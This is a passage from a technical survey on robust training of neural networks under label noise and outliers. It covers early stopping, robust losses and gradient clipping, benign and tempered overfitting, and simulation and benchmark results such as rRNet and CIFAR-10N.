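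Li and colleagues also looked for this structure in real data. They used 10,000 photos of aeroplanes and cars and a network with about 270,000 weights. Only 10 to 20 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest, and the pattern was similar before and after training.

If all inputs in a cluster are identical, the small singular values are zero and the network cannot fit the deviations. Its predictions then stay within 4ε of the correct labels however long training continues, so early stopping is unnecessary.

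### How far the weights must move

A related result bounds how far the weights must move from their starting values. If a network is to fit labels that differ by g at two inputs a distance h apart, its weights must move by at least the order of g/h. With s wrong labels in a cluster, the required distance grows by a further factor of √s, provided s is no larger than the number of input variables per observation. When the cluster centres are distinct, the weights need to move only about √K to fit the correct labels.

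With ten clusters, h = 0.01 and g = 2, and ignoring constants, fitting the correct labels requires the weights to move a distance of about 3 from their starting values. Fitting a single wrong label requires a distance of 200, and fitting 25 wrong labels in one cluster requires 1,000. Li and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing the squared distance from the starting weights as an alternative to early stopping. This would keep the weights near their starting values without requiring the analyst to choose when to stop.

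### What the early-stopping theorem leaves open

The theorem covers new inputs only within distance h of a known cluster centre, and it assumes that all inputs this close to the same centre have the same correct label. It therefore excludes inputs between clusters and targets that vary smoothly, such as rent as a function of size. It also gives no rate at which the error falls with n, and Li and colleagues write that they do not address generalisation in the traditional sense. The result does not cover deep networks or ReLU activations, and it does not protect a cluster in which most labels are wrong, such as the rent-office district where every rent was recorded wrongly.

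It also does not protect against large outliers. A more general version of the theorem allows labels of any size, but its error bound grows in proportion to the size of the corruption, because the network still learns cluster averages. Suppose 99 of 100 identical flats have a rent of 1,000 euros and a clerk enters the last one as 100,000. A network trained with squared loss would then predict 1,990 euros for all of them.

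The Huber loss would help here. Because the flats are identical, the network cannot fit the outlier separately, so the outlier's residual stays large and the threshold τ limits its effect on the prediction. With τ = 100 euros, the prediction would rise by only about one euro. This calculation suggests that early stopping and robust losses complement each other, because early stopping keeps the network from fitting outliers individually and the robust loss limits their effect on the shared prediction. There seems to be no theorem proving this for networks trained on heavy-tailed labels.

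### Gradient clipping as a robust loss

Many engineers clip gradients to keep training stable. If the norm of the gradient exceeds a threshold τ, they scale the gradient down to norm τ. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) show in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping is sometimes equivalent to changing the loss.

For a linear model trained on one observation at a time, the gradient is the pull ψ(r) times the input X. Under squared loss, clipping this gradient to norm τ is equivalent to using the Huber loss with threshold τ/‖X‖. Because this threshold falls as the input's norm ‖X‖ grows, clipping also limits the influence of leverage points, which the ordinary Huber loss does not. In the earlier regression through the origin, one false observation at X = 100 moved the slope to 1,000 under the absolute loss. If each observation's gradient is clipped to a norm of at most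 1, and the 99 clean observations lie exactly on a line with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the false observation moves the slope by about 0.03.

In practice, most training clips the average gradient of each batch, which gives much less protection than clipping each gradient before averaging. Suppose 31 observations in a batch each have a gradient of +1 and one outlier has a gradient of −10,000. The average is about −312, and clipping it at 1 gives −1, so the step is moderate in size but still goes in the outlier's direction. Clipping each gradient first would give +0.94. If 1% of the data are outliers, about 28% of batches of 32 contain at least one, and if 5% are, about 81% do. Menon and colleagues point out that batch clipping does not correspond to any fixed change in the loss, because how it treats each observation depends on the rest of the batch.

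Clipping is even less useful for wrong class labels. With two classes, a network computes a score and converts it into a probability f for the given label. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the score has size 1 − f, which never exceeds 1, so extreme gradients are not the main problem. A label that contradicts a confident prediction still produces a gradient close to 1 in size, and clipping at a lower level only makes the gradients of different examples more equal. Menon and colleagues prove that for any loss clipped this way, there is a perfectly separable dataset on which uniform label noise makes the linear classifier that minimizes the loss no better than guessing.

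They therefore clip only the derivative of −log f with respect to f, which is −1/f, and leave the conversion from scores to probabilities unchanged. The loss equals cross-entropy when f is above 1/τ and is linear in f below it. The table compares the gradients with respect to the score for two classes.

| Probability f of the given label | Cross-entropy | Pull clipped at 0.5 | Derivative in f clipped at τ = 10 |
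|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The modified loss in the last column is redescending, as is generalised cross-entropy. For this loss, Menon and colleagues prove that the best classifier for clean data has a limited excess risk on data with uniform label noise. The guarantee is fairly weak, because it does not bound the clean error of a classifier trained on the noisy labels. They also tested the loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with noise affecting each label with probability 0.6. Ordinary cross-entropy reached 40.6% accuracy on clean test photos, standard clipping 44.2% and the modified loss 72.2%.

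*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) limits the scores themselves. If the scores of two classes must lie between −1 and 1, each label's probability stays between 0.12 and 0.88, and cross-entropy cannot exceed about 2.1. The network can then never reach zero loss, but it can still give every wrong label a probability of 0.88. In one test with input-dependent label noise on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy from 68.4% to 86.6%.

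None of these forms of clipping increases the training loss of an interpolating regression network, because all its gradients are already zero. Clipping can change only the path that training takes to interpolation and how long it takes.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

If a network does fit every label, its accuracy on new inputs depends on how much the noisy labels affect its predictions there. In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues divided overfitting into three types. Overfitting is benign if the excess error on new data goes to zero as the training set grows, and tempered if it settles at a positive constant. It is catastrophic if the error grows without limit or, in classification, if the predictions end up no better than guessing.

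*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) restates the distinction between benign and tempered overfitting in terms of information. Every interpolating model stores all the noise in its training labels. In benign overfitting, none of this noise appears in predictions at new inputs, while in tempered overfitting a fixed fraction does. We therefore cannot tell which case applies from how well a network has memorised its training set.

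The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, is a simple example of tempered overfitting. If 10% of the labels in a two-class problem are flipped at random, about 10% of the rule's predictions are wrong even when n is very large.

Proofs for networks cover rather special settings. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, summarise several earlier results:

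| Setting | Overfitting |
|---|---|
| Two-layer network, same correct label everywhere, some labels flipped, at least about n² log n input dimensions | Benign |
| The same problem with one input dimension | Tempered |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights that fit noisy data, one input dimension | Tempered in absolute error, catastrophic in squared error |
| Threshold network with binary weights | Tempered |

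For 1,000 observations, n² log n is about 7 million, so the benign result requires far more input variables than most tabular datasets have. High dimension helps because random inputs are then nearly perpendicular, so the network can fit a wrong label along a direction that hardly affects its prediction for any new input. In one dimension, fitting a wrong label disturbs the predictions between the two neighbouring inputs. The same predictions can be tempered in absolute error and catastrophic in squared error because squaring gives much more weight to rare, very large errors.

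*Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) extends the analysis to transformers trained on data with flipped labels. Whether overfitting is benign or harmful depends on the sample size and the strength of the signal relative to the noise in the inputs, but not on the share of flipped labels.

### Smoothness is not enough

Karhadkar and colleagues prove that a preference for smooth functions in training can be harmful when the number of input dimensions is fixed. They measure smoothness by the size of a function's derivatives up to some order, and consider every interpolating function whose measure is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. For a certain range of orders, the error of all these functions stays above a positive constant as n grows. With three input dimensions and a measure based on squared derivatives, this range includes order two.

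With n training inputs, the region around each one typically has a volume of order 1/n. Suppose a function fits every label and is nearly as smooth as possible. After fitting an isolated wrong label, it cannot return to the truth over a distance much shorter than the width of the surrounding region, so it is wrong on a fixed share of that region. If a fixed share of the n labels is wrong, these errors together cover a fixed share of the input space.

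Narrow spikes would avoid the damage from fitting noisy labels, but they are too rough for this class of functions. In the lower bounds for heavy-tailed noise, narrow spikes let a network be wrong elsewhere without raising its training loss. If a network fits every label anyway, spikes are the least harmful way to fit the noise. Whether they help depends on the function that training produces between them. The theorem applies to a network only if training finds a function close to the smoothest one that fits every label, which nobody has shown for deep networks in general.

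Even in a much simpler method, benign overfitting can depend on an exact parameter choice. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) studies a weighted average of all training labels, where closer inputs count for more. A single exponent controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Overfitting is benign when the exponent equals the number of input dimensions. It can be catastrophic when the exponent is smaller, because distant labels have too much influence, and is tempered when the exponent is larger, because the closest labels dominate.

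### Interpolation with heavy tails and large outliers

Most of this work assumes flipped class labels or light-tailed noise. Karhadkar and colleagues require sub-Gaussian labels, as does *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) for general minimum-norm linear models.

*A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property* (2022) is an exception. It proves that when the noise in linear regression has slightly more than four finite moments, the minimum-norm interpolator overfits benignly under the same conditions on the inputs as with Gaussian noise, up to constants. Heavy-tailed noise does little harm here because the model spreads each error over many directions that barely affect new predictions.

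This still does not protect against contamination. The minimum-norm interpolator is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. If one label goes to infinity, so does the prediction at any new input where that label has a nonzero weight. Using the Huber loss does not help, because training until the model interpolates gives the same function.

*On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers* (2020) compares interpolation with regularisation when an adversary chooses the errors. For linear models with a simple underlying structure, both achieve the same worst-case rates, which depend on the total size of the errors. Despite these equal rates, regularisation can be far more accurate under ordinary Gaussian noise. If only s of p inputs matter, the noise has variance σ² and there are n samples, the squared error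 of regularisation is of order σ²s log(p/s)/n, while that of the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute weights is of order σ². For s = 10, p = 10,000 and n = 1,000, the regularised error is about 0.07σ², ignoring constants.

For deep networks, the closest result on large outliers is by Madhow and Wang, who draw the weights at random from all settings that fit the labels. Their bound depends only logarithmically on the maximum size of the corruption, although the permitted range of the weights must grow with that size. The bound limits how often the network misses f₀, but not by how much it misses. Clamping the outputs to a known range turns the result into a bound on the average error.

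The guarantee also holds only over a limited range of sample sizes. When a fixed share of labels is wrong and the depth grows in proportion to n, the bound eventually increases with log n and becomes vacuous. No theorem seems to prove benign or tempered overfitting for deep networks trained by gradient descent on labels with only a few finite moments.

### Stopping early or training to the end

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the two approaches. It analyses kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between a new input and each training input, and which also approximates very wide networks whose weights barely change during training. A fraction ε of the labels are random signs, and the rest follow a linear rule. The number of observations grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions.

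In this limit, the kernel splits into two parts. A linear part of strength μ₁ learns the rule, while the rest, of strength μ₂, acts separately on each training input and allows the model to memorise its label. Whether early stopping helps depends only on the ratio of these strengths and on ε, although the best moment to stop also depends on other factors, such as the number of observations per input dimension. If μ₁/μ₂ is at most

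c(ε) = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2),

the test error falls until the model interpolates. If the ratio is larger, the error eventually rises and early stopping is better. The threshold is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random, 0.83 at 20% and 0.44 at 50%.

For the kernel exp(x·x′/d), where d is the number of dimensions, the formulas give a ratio of 1.18, so early stopping helps once more than about 4% of the labels are random. But in a family of kernels that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped in detail, stopping at the best moment lowered the test error by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

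When the ratio equals c(ε), the interpolating model has the lowest test error of any kernel in the family at any stopping time. This works because the memorising part, much like a set of narrow spikes, fits the random labels at the training inputs and has almost no effect elsewhere. At new inputs, it acts as a penalty on large weights. An analyst whose kernel has too strong a linear part can reach exactly the same error without interpolating by adding such a penalty explicitly.

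Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled photos of cats and dogs and 1,400 photos of cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks became worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars' labels. Large, deep networks reached their best accuracy only after they had fitted every random label, and early stopping brought no visible benefit. The same happened with cross-entropy loss, with data augmentation, and when the randomly labelled photos showed cats and dogs instead of cars.

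These experiments limit how far the theorem of Li and colleagues can explain current networks. Their mechanism still describes why networks fit correct labels first, but it does not imply that fitting the wrong ones later must do harm. Two theoretical studies from 2025, one by Han, Huang and colleagues and the other by Montanari and Urbani, found that shallow networks eventually deteriorate, which agrees with the experiments on small networks. Why large, deep networks behave differently remains unexplained.

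For wrong class labels, then, the better choice depends on the architecture and can be checked on held-out data in a particular case. For heavy-tailed or grossly corrupted numerical outputs, it is safer to use a robust loss and to stop or regularise before interpolation. The kernel analysis uses labels of −1 and 1, and its predictions are weighted sums of the labels, so a label of a million would shift them a million times as much as a label of 1. A robust loss can limit the influence of such outliers only if their residuals stay large, which requires stopping or regularising before the network fits them. The supporting theorems, however, cover robust losses separately from stopping or regularisation.

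Choosing when to stop training also requires care, because the held-out data may contain outliers too. Suppose one of 1,000 held-out labels is wrong by 1,000. If the prediction at that input moves by 0.1 towards the wrong label, the mean squared error falls by about 0.2, which could easily outweigh a loss of accuracy on the other 999 points. The mean absolute error would fall by only 0.0001.

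## Simulation studies with planted outliers

Many of the theorems concern networks at or near the lowest possible training loss, whereas a simulation tests the networks that a standard optimiser finds. Because the researcher chooses f₀ and plants the outliers, the researcher can also measure how far each trained network is from f₀. The results hold only for the functions, networks and outliers tried.

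### Six losses on small networks

The broadest comparison is by Werner, who trained networks in 15,552 settings on 100 datasets each. Each dataset had 150 observations with 5 inputs, 500 with 20, or 1,000 with 50. The target was a linear function of the inputs or one of two curves applied to that function. The networks had two hidden layers of ten neurons or ten layers of five, and none had more than about 630 weights. Their neurons were logistic, with outputs between 0 and 1, or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

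Werner replaced 10%, 25% or 40% of the training data with values around 10, 100 or 1,000. The replaced values were outputs in some settings, whole input vectors in others, and single entries scattered over inputs and outputs in still others. Scattered errors can affect almost every observation, because with 50 inputs, corrupting 10% of the entries leaves only about 0.5% of the observations fully intact.

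Squared loss performed worst, with a test error in some settings more than a million times that of the robust losses. Trimming the largest 10% of the losses helped little, but trimming 25% or 50% gave some of the best results. Trimming 25% sometimes failed when 40% of the data were contaminated, and heavy trimming sometimes worsened results on clean data. Werner recommends replacing squared loss with trimmed squares or the Huber loss.

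The Huber loss did well when Werner rescaled the outputs to between 0 and 1 and used logistic neurons, but it failed under heavy contamination. Werner set the loss's threshold τ to the median absolute value of the current residuals. More outliers raise this median and therefore τ, so each outlier also has more influence on the fit. For example, if the network is a single constant, the clean noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and all the outliers lie far above the clean data, the fitted constant is too high by about 0.15 with 10% outliers, 0.5 with 25% and 2.2 with 40%.

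Corrupted inputs did little damage to networks with logistic neurons but a lot to those with softplus neurons. A logistic neuron's output is already close to its limit for large inputs, so an input of 1,000 has hardly more effect than one of 10. This limit does not protect against corrupted outputs in the training data.

The average errors are hard to interpret because Werner averaged only the runs that converged within a fixed number of passes through the data, so the averages for two losses may come from different datasets. Convergence also did not indicate a good fit. Without output rescaling, deep logistic networks trained with squared loss often had a larger share of runs converge on contaminated data than on clean data, apparently because they nearly fitted the outliers, and their test errors were very large.

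The other problem is that one of the target curves, |z|^(−2/3), goes to infinity at z = 0. With Gaussian inputs, its values have infinite variance even without planted outliers. Every network then has an infinite expected squared error, and a few test points near z = 0 dominate the average test error. This affects a third of the settings.

### Why Tukey's loss stalled

Tukey's biweight was the least convincing of the robust losses, which Werner attributes to vanishing gradients. In some of the hardest settings, training stopped after one or two passes because every residual was beyond the cutoff, so every gradient was zero. In others, training needed very many passes.

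Much of this comes from the cutoff. The standard value of 4.685 is in units of the noise scale, but Werner applied it to the raw residuals. With 50 inputs and a linear target, the signal has a standard deviation of about 7. If an untrained network predicts roughly 0, about half of the clean observations start with residuals beyond the cutoff.

Rescaling the outputs to between 0 and 1 creates the opposite problem. If the largest outlier is 1,000 and the clean outputs are close to 0, one rescaled unit equals about 1,000 original units, so the cutoff is about 4,700 on the original scale. As long as the predictions also stay between 0 and 1, every outlier keeps at least 91% of the weight it would have under squared loss. Werner's results are therefore evidence against a badly scaled Tukey loss, not against redescending losses in general.

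### Simulations with the β-divergence

The β-divergence loss of Ghosh and Jana is also redescending, but networks trained well with it in their own simulations. They tested their method, rRNet, on seven known functions with 100 to 800 observations and networks of 16 to 10,351 weights. For each function they generated 1,000 datasets and gave large errors to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the observations.

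The next table shows the results for the largest network, which learnt a wave whose frequency increases towards one end. The ordinary noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the planted errors had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The figures are mean squared errors on clean test data, where noise alone contributes 0.01.

| Loss | No outliers | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.0126 | 0.0702 | 0.2013 | 0.4102 |
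| Absolute | 0.0137 | 0.0148 | 0.0173 | 0.0256 |
| Huber | 0.0131 | 0.0149 | 0.0243 | 0.0667 |
| Liano | 0.0127 | 0.0212 | 0.0463 | 0.1060 |
| Tukey | 0.0132 | 0.0130 | 0.0137 | 0.0181 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0127 | 0.0132 | 0.1156 | 0.3148 |
| β = 0.3 | 0.0131 | 0.0133 | 0.0135 | 0.0140 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.0138 | 0.0140 | 0.0141 | 0.0145 |
| β = 1 | 0.0164 | 0.0162 | 0.0159 | 0.0159 |

Under squared loss, most of the error caused by the outliers comes from a constant upward shift in the network's output. If 30% of the observations have errors that average 2, the mean output rises by 0.6 everywhere, which adds 0.36 to the squared error.

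With β = 0.1, the method withstood 10% contamination but not 20%. One reason is that outliers can inflate the estimate of σ, which increases the weight they receive. With 20% contamination, the least-squares residuals have a standard deviation of about 0.92, and a typical outlier is 1.6 above the fit. If σ is 0.92, that outlier keeps 86% of its weight at β = 0.1 but only 47% at β = 0.5, so at β = 0.1 the outliers can retain enough weight to keep a bad fit from improving.

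These finite errors do not contradict the 50% breakdown theorem, which concerns outliers that move to infinity. But the theorem is a poor guide to how much contamination a given β can handle. The lower bound of β/(1 + β) for simpler models, which is 9% at β = 0.1, fits these results better.

Across the seven functions, β = 0.3 was usually the best choice at 20% and 30% contamination, and it performed only slightly worse on clean data. For one function at 30% contamination, β = 0.5 was better, with a test error of 0.0128 compared with 0.0218 at β = 0.3.

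### Corrupted inputs and memorised labels

For one function of two variables, Ghosh and Jana corrupted the inputs as well as the outputs. With 30% contamination, the test error was 0.230 under squared loss, 0.224 under Huber loss and 0.220 under absolute loss, but 0.013 under Tukey loss and 0.008 with β = 0.3. These results match the theory of leverage points.

Even so, the outliers did less damage than they could have, evidently because they distorted the fit mostly outside the region of the clean data. The clean inputs filled a square from −1 to 1, while the outliers' inputs were spread from −10 to 10, so about 99% of them lay outside the square. The outliers' outputs averaged 10. If their inputs had fallen inside the square, they would have shifted a least-squares fit there by about 3 and added about 9 to the squared error.

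Another function had seven inputs, and its network had 2,011 weights for only 200 observations. The table gives the test errors, each of which includes 1 from noise.

| Loss | No outliers | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 2.78 | 8.29 | 14.87 | 23.31 |
| Absolute | 2.12 | 4.44 | 8.68 | 14.41 |
| Huber | 2.24 | 5.31 | 10.37 | 16.59 |
| Tukey | 13.67 | 10.88 | 9.29 | 7.17 |
| β = 0.3 | 2.16 | 2.29 | 2.60 | 3.10 |

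Networks trained with the squared, absolute or Huber loss nearly memorised the data. At 30% contamination, their mean squared training error was at most 0.041 after discarding the largest 30% of the errors, even though the clean noise had variance 1. The interpolation argument in the previous section implies that the choice of loss matters less when networks come this close to memorising the data, and here it changed the test error by less than a factor of two. With β = 0.3, training largely avoided fitting the outliers.

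That does not mean the network learnt the function well. Based on the function's formula, predicting its average value for every input would give a test error of 2.58. Least squares had a higher error than this even on clean data, and so did β = 0.3 at 20% and 30% contamination.

All these planted errors are simple. Werner, like Ghosh and Jana, corrupted observations at random, and most of the false outputs lay on one side of the truth. Neither study tested errors concentrated in one part of the input space.

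### How much of the gain comes from the loss

Some of rRNet's advantage may come from better optimisation. On clean data, the network trained with β = 0.1 had a lower squared training error than the one trained by least squares for four of the seven functions (0.0121 against 0.0156 for a smooth function of two variables). Least-squares training is meant to minimise this error, so it must have stopped short of the minimum. rRNet trains in repeated rounds of 100 passes, so its networks may have reached a lower error because they trained for longer.

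The comparison with trimmed squares is also uninformative. For most functions, trimmed squares had almost the same errors as least squares, so the rule for choosing how many observations to drop must have dropped almost none. Trimming a fixed share of the data worked much better in Werner's study.

Tukey's loss did nearly as well as rRNet on several functions but failed on the one with seven inputs, even without outliers. Its clean test error on that function was 13.7, only slightly better than the 14.5 a network would get by always predicting 0. In most runs, training seems to have made little progress. For another function, Ghosh and Jana gave the Tukey network extra neurons because it did poorly without them.

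Several differences between the two studies could explain why the β-divergence trained well while Tukey's loss stalled in Werner's settings. The most likely explanation is that rRNet keeps re-estimating the noise scale σ during training, whereas Werner's cutoff was fixed. The planted errors in the rRNet study were also much smaller than Werner's largest ones.

The shape of the loss and the optimiser probably matter too. The β-divergence weight never reaches exactly zero, and Ghosh and Jana used Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁵ therefore still produces almost a full step. Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor, so a steady gradient of 10⁻¹¹ produces only about a thousandth of a full step.

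Werner used resilient backpropagation, which uses only the sign of each gradient and ignores its size. But it cannot move when the gradient is exactly zero, and Werner's stopping rule ended training once every partial derivative fell below 0.01. Neither study varied these factors one at a time. A useful test would be to train with Tukey's loss using rRNet's starting point, scale estimate and optimiser.

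### Three real regression datasets

Ghosh and Jana also predicted the noise of aircraft wing sections, the strength of concrete and house prices in Boston, using networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 21 neurons. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn after training on the rest. They discarded the largest 20% of the squared test errors and averaged the others. In the next table, the figures for wing noise and house prices are multiplied by 100.

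| Loss | Wing noise | Concrete | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.145 | 14.04 | 0.172 |
| Absolute | 0.126 | 11.63 | 0.153 |
| Huber | 0.125 | 12.37 | 0.157 |
| Tukey | 0.114 | 12.08 | 0.150 |
| Best β | 0.113 (β = 0.3) | 10.95 (β = 0.5) | 0.144 (β = 0.3) |

The best β reduced the error by 16% to 22% compared with squared loss. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Ghosh and Jana chose β from five values using the same scores they then compared with the other methods' scores. On the wing data, Tukey's loss was almost as good.

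Discarding the largest errors also favours methods that ignore part of the data, as it does when choosing β. Suppose eight of ten similar houses are worth 20 and two are worth 50. Predicting the mean, 26, gives a mean squared error of 144, while predicting 20 gives 180. If we discard the two largest errors, these fall to 36 and 0, so ignoring the expensive houses looks better. Ghosh and Jana take the robust methods' lower errors as a sign that the datasets contain outliers, but genuine prices that are skewed could also produce lower errors.

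### Interpolation with thousands of predictors

The network that memorised its outliers had about ten times as many weights as observations. *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (Werner, 2026) tested linear regression with up to 100 times as many predictors as observations, using 50 training observations and between 5 and 5,000 predictors. Only 20 predictors affected the output. Werner added the value 100 either to 10%, 25% or 50% of the outputs, or to a tenth of the entries in 10%, 25% or 50% of the input rows, and repeated each simulation 500 times.

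Werner compared the minimum-norm interpolator, which is not robust, with Huber and Tukey regression, a version of least trimmed squares for many predictors, and robust boosting, which combines many simple models. With enough predictors, the interpolator had a lower test error than any of the robust methods.

Double descent is a pattern in which the test error first falls as a model grows, then rises to a peak where the model can just fit all the data, and then falls again. With corrupted outputs, the first descent was missing, and the interpolator's error rose up to 50 predictors and then fell. At 5,000 predictors, it was comparable to the error after training on clean data. Corrupted inputs hardly changed the curve.

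A short calculation explains the descent. With n observations and d independent standard Gaussian predictors, where d is greater than n + 1, adding 100 to m of the outputs raises the interpolator's expected squared error by

m × 100²/(d − n − 1).

With five of the 50 outputs corrupted, this is about 5,600 for 60 predictors, 1,000 for 100, 110 for 500 and 10 for 5,000. As in benign overfitting, the model spreads each outlier over many directions that barely affect new predictions.

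The same spreading also removes most of the signal. The interpolator captures only a fraction n/d of the signal's variance, which is 1% at 5,000 predictors, so it predicts almost 0 for every new input. If the signal has variance 20 and the noise variance 4, its error after clean training is about 23.8, while always predicting 0 gives 24. Five outliers raise the error to about 34. The interpolator resists the outliers here only because its training data have little effect on its predictions for new inputs. In Werner's clean simulations with strong signals, the error after the peak never fell back to its level at 20 predictors.

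It takes more predictors to make larger outliers harmless. Werner also added 10,000 to some outputs in samples of 200, and the interpolator's error followed the same curve at a much higher level. With 20 such outliers and 4,000 predictors, the formula gives an extra squared error of about 530,000. Having many predictors therefore does not raise the breakdown point.

The robust competitors also had disadvantages. Huber regression began its descent at about the point where it fitted all the training data. If it started from zero and was trained to interpolation, it would reach the same solution as least squares, so the remaining differences may come from its starting point or from the limit of 100 training steps. With half of the outputs corrupted, trimmed squares had a test error of around 5,000 regardless of the number of predictors. We would expect this if it kept the wrong half of the data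 in half of the repetitions, since 100²/2 = 5,000.

### From linear models to networks

Very wide networks that behave almost like linear models might spread outliers in the same way. This is only a hypothesis, and Werner knows of no theorem on double descent with contaminated data, even for linear models.

One reason for doubt is that the effect depends on predictors with mean zero. When Werner gave the predictors a mean of 5, the interpolator's error under corrupted outputs fell after the peak, but only to about its level with very few predictors. The inputs then share a large common component, which acts like a constant term, and the model predicts roughly the average training output. If 10% of the outputs are too high by 100, every prediction rises by about 10, which adds about 100 to the squared error however many predictors there are. Hidden ReLU neurons never produce negative values,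 so their outputs generally have positive means, and most networks also have a constant term in the output layer.

Ghosh and Jana's seven-input network allows a rough check of the formula. At 30% contamination, its training data had 60 outliers with a mean square of about 50. If each of the 2,011 weights counted as an independent predictor, the formula would give an increase in squared error of 60 × 50/1,810, or about 1.7, and the shift in the average output would add about 2.3. The test error under squared loss actually rose by 20.5. Weights are not independent predictors, so the formula need not apply, but the gap is a reason not to use the number of weights to predict how much harm memorised outliers will do.

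The large errors of Werner's 2022 deep networks on the smallest datasets do not rule out that much larger networks spread outliers harmlessly. The deep networks had about twice as many weights as observations there. In the linear model, that ratio is still close to the error peak, so large errors would not be surprising in either case.

### Testing the predicted convergence rates

None of these simulations tests the convergence rates for heavy-tailed noise. Ghosh and Jana used one sample size for each function, and Werner's 2022 study increased the number of inputs along with the sample size.

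Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness*, prove upper bounds on the error of the two-step method for estimating expected shortfall when both steps use the same data. If the lower tail has two finite moments and the quantile and shortfall functions have dimension-adjusted smoothness γ = 1, the bounds match those for estimating a mean, which are n^(−1/4) with the Huber loss and n^(−1/5) with least squares, up to logarithmic factors.

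Such rates are hard to tell apart in a simulation, because a hundredfold increase in data reduces the error by a factor of 3.2 at the first rate and 2.5 at the second. To observe the difference, a researcher would have to enlarge the network and raise the Huber threshold as the theorems require, while keeping the optimisation error much smaller than the difference.

The choice of noise also matters, because a fixed distribution might not produce the slow rate for least squares. A simulation could instead use the changing distribution from the lower bound, but gradient descent might still not find the bad near-minimiser.

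## Experiments on benchmark and real datasets with wrong labels

In the best-known experiment on wrong labels, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every training photo in CIFAR-10 a random label and trained standard image networks on the result (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016). An Inception network with about 1.65 million weights fitted all 50,000 labels. Its accuracy on test photos was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Training needed no new settings and took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about a million training photos in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

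Until then, the usual explanations for a network's accuracy on new data were that it could fit only a limited range of functions, or that regularisation restricted it. Random labels undermine the first explanation. A guarantee that covers every function a network can fit must also hold for random labels, where the training error is zero and the test error is 90%, so it cannot rule out a 90% test error for true labels either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same argument: if training effectively chose only among simple functions, the networks would have had a high training error on random labels.

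Regularisation does not explain the test accuracy either. Inception trained on the true labels still reached 85.8% test accuracy without data augmentation or the penalty on large weights, compared with 89.1% with both. Even with regularisation, the ImageNet network fitted about 90% of the random labels.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted every label, and the final test error rose steadily with the share of randomised labels. Later work, described above, showed that networks usually fit the correct labels first and that memorising the wrong ones is not always harmful.

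### Labels that people got wrong

Most experiments use artificial label errors, which are easy to add at a chosen rate. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared these with real mistakes. They paid online workers to relabel the training photos of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and treated the original labels as correct.

For CIFAR-10N, three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 photo. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. The Worst version of the dataset uses a wrong label whenever at least one worker gave one, so 40.2% of its labels are wrong. If all photos were equally hard, the figure would be about 44%, so the mistakes cluster on certain photos. CIFAR-100N has one worker's label per photo, and 40.2% of them are wrong. In Clothing1M, which has a million clothing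 photos in 14 categories, an estimated 38% of the labels are wrong, based on a verified subset.

Annotators confuse classes that look alike. In CIFAR-10N, many of the errors are mix-ups between trucks and cars, while most other pairs of classes are rarely confused. In CIFAR-100N, the most common label for photos of pine trees, shrews and streetcars is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem on absolute error under class-dependent noise requires the correct label to be the most common one in every class, so it does not cover this dataset. Some of the errors are also debatable. For example, a photo of a man holding a flatfish has the official label "flatfish", but annotators tended to choose "man".

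Wei and colleagues then generated artificial label errors that matched the average confusion between classes in the human labels but were placed at random within each class. The next table gives test accuracies for the Worst labels. The artificial column is calculated from the accuracies on human labels and the gaps that Wei and colleagues report.

| Method | Artificial errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
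| Cross-entropy | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Forward correction | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| Co-teaching+ (two networks select low-loss photos) | 85.9% | 83.3% |
| CAL (designed for input-dependent noise) | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| DivideMix (treats suspect photos as unlabelled) | 92.9% | 92.6% |

The first four methods are within about one point of each other on artificial errors, but almost eight points apart on human errors, where their order is nearly reversed. Results on artificial errors alone would have given no reason to prefer CAL to plain cross-entropy.

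The likely reason is that the two kinds of error fall on different photos. An artificial error usually lands on a typical photo, surrounded by similar photos with correct labels, so the network can fit it only as an exception. People make mistakes on blurred or unusual photos, which often resemble each other, so a network can fit many of the wrong labels at once. Wei and colleagues found that networks became confident in wrong labels more readily when people had made the errors. Forward correction also assumes that every photo in a class has the same error probabilities, which is not true of human errors. On CIFAR-100N, however, the gap was only 1.2 points for cross-entropy and about zero for forward correction, so human errors are not always much harder to handle.

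### Errors in the test data

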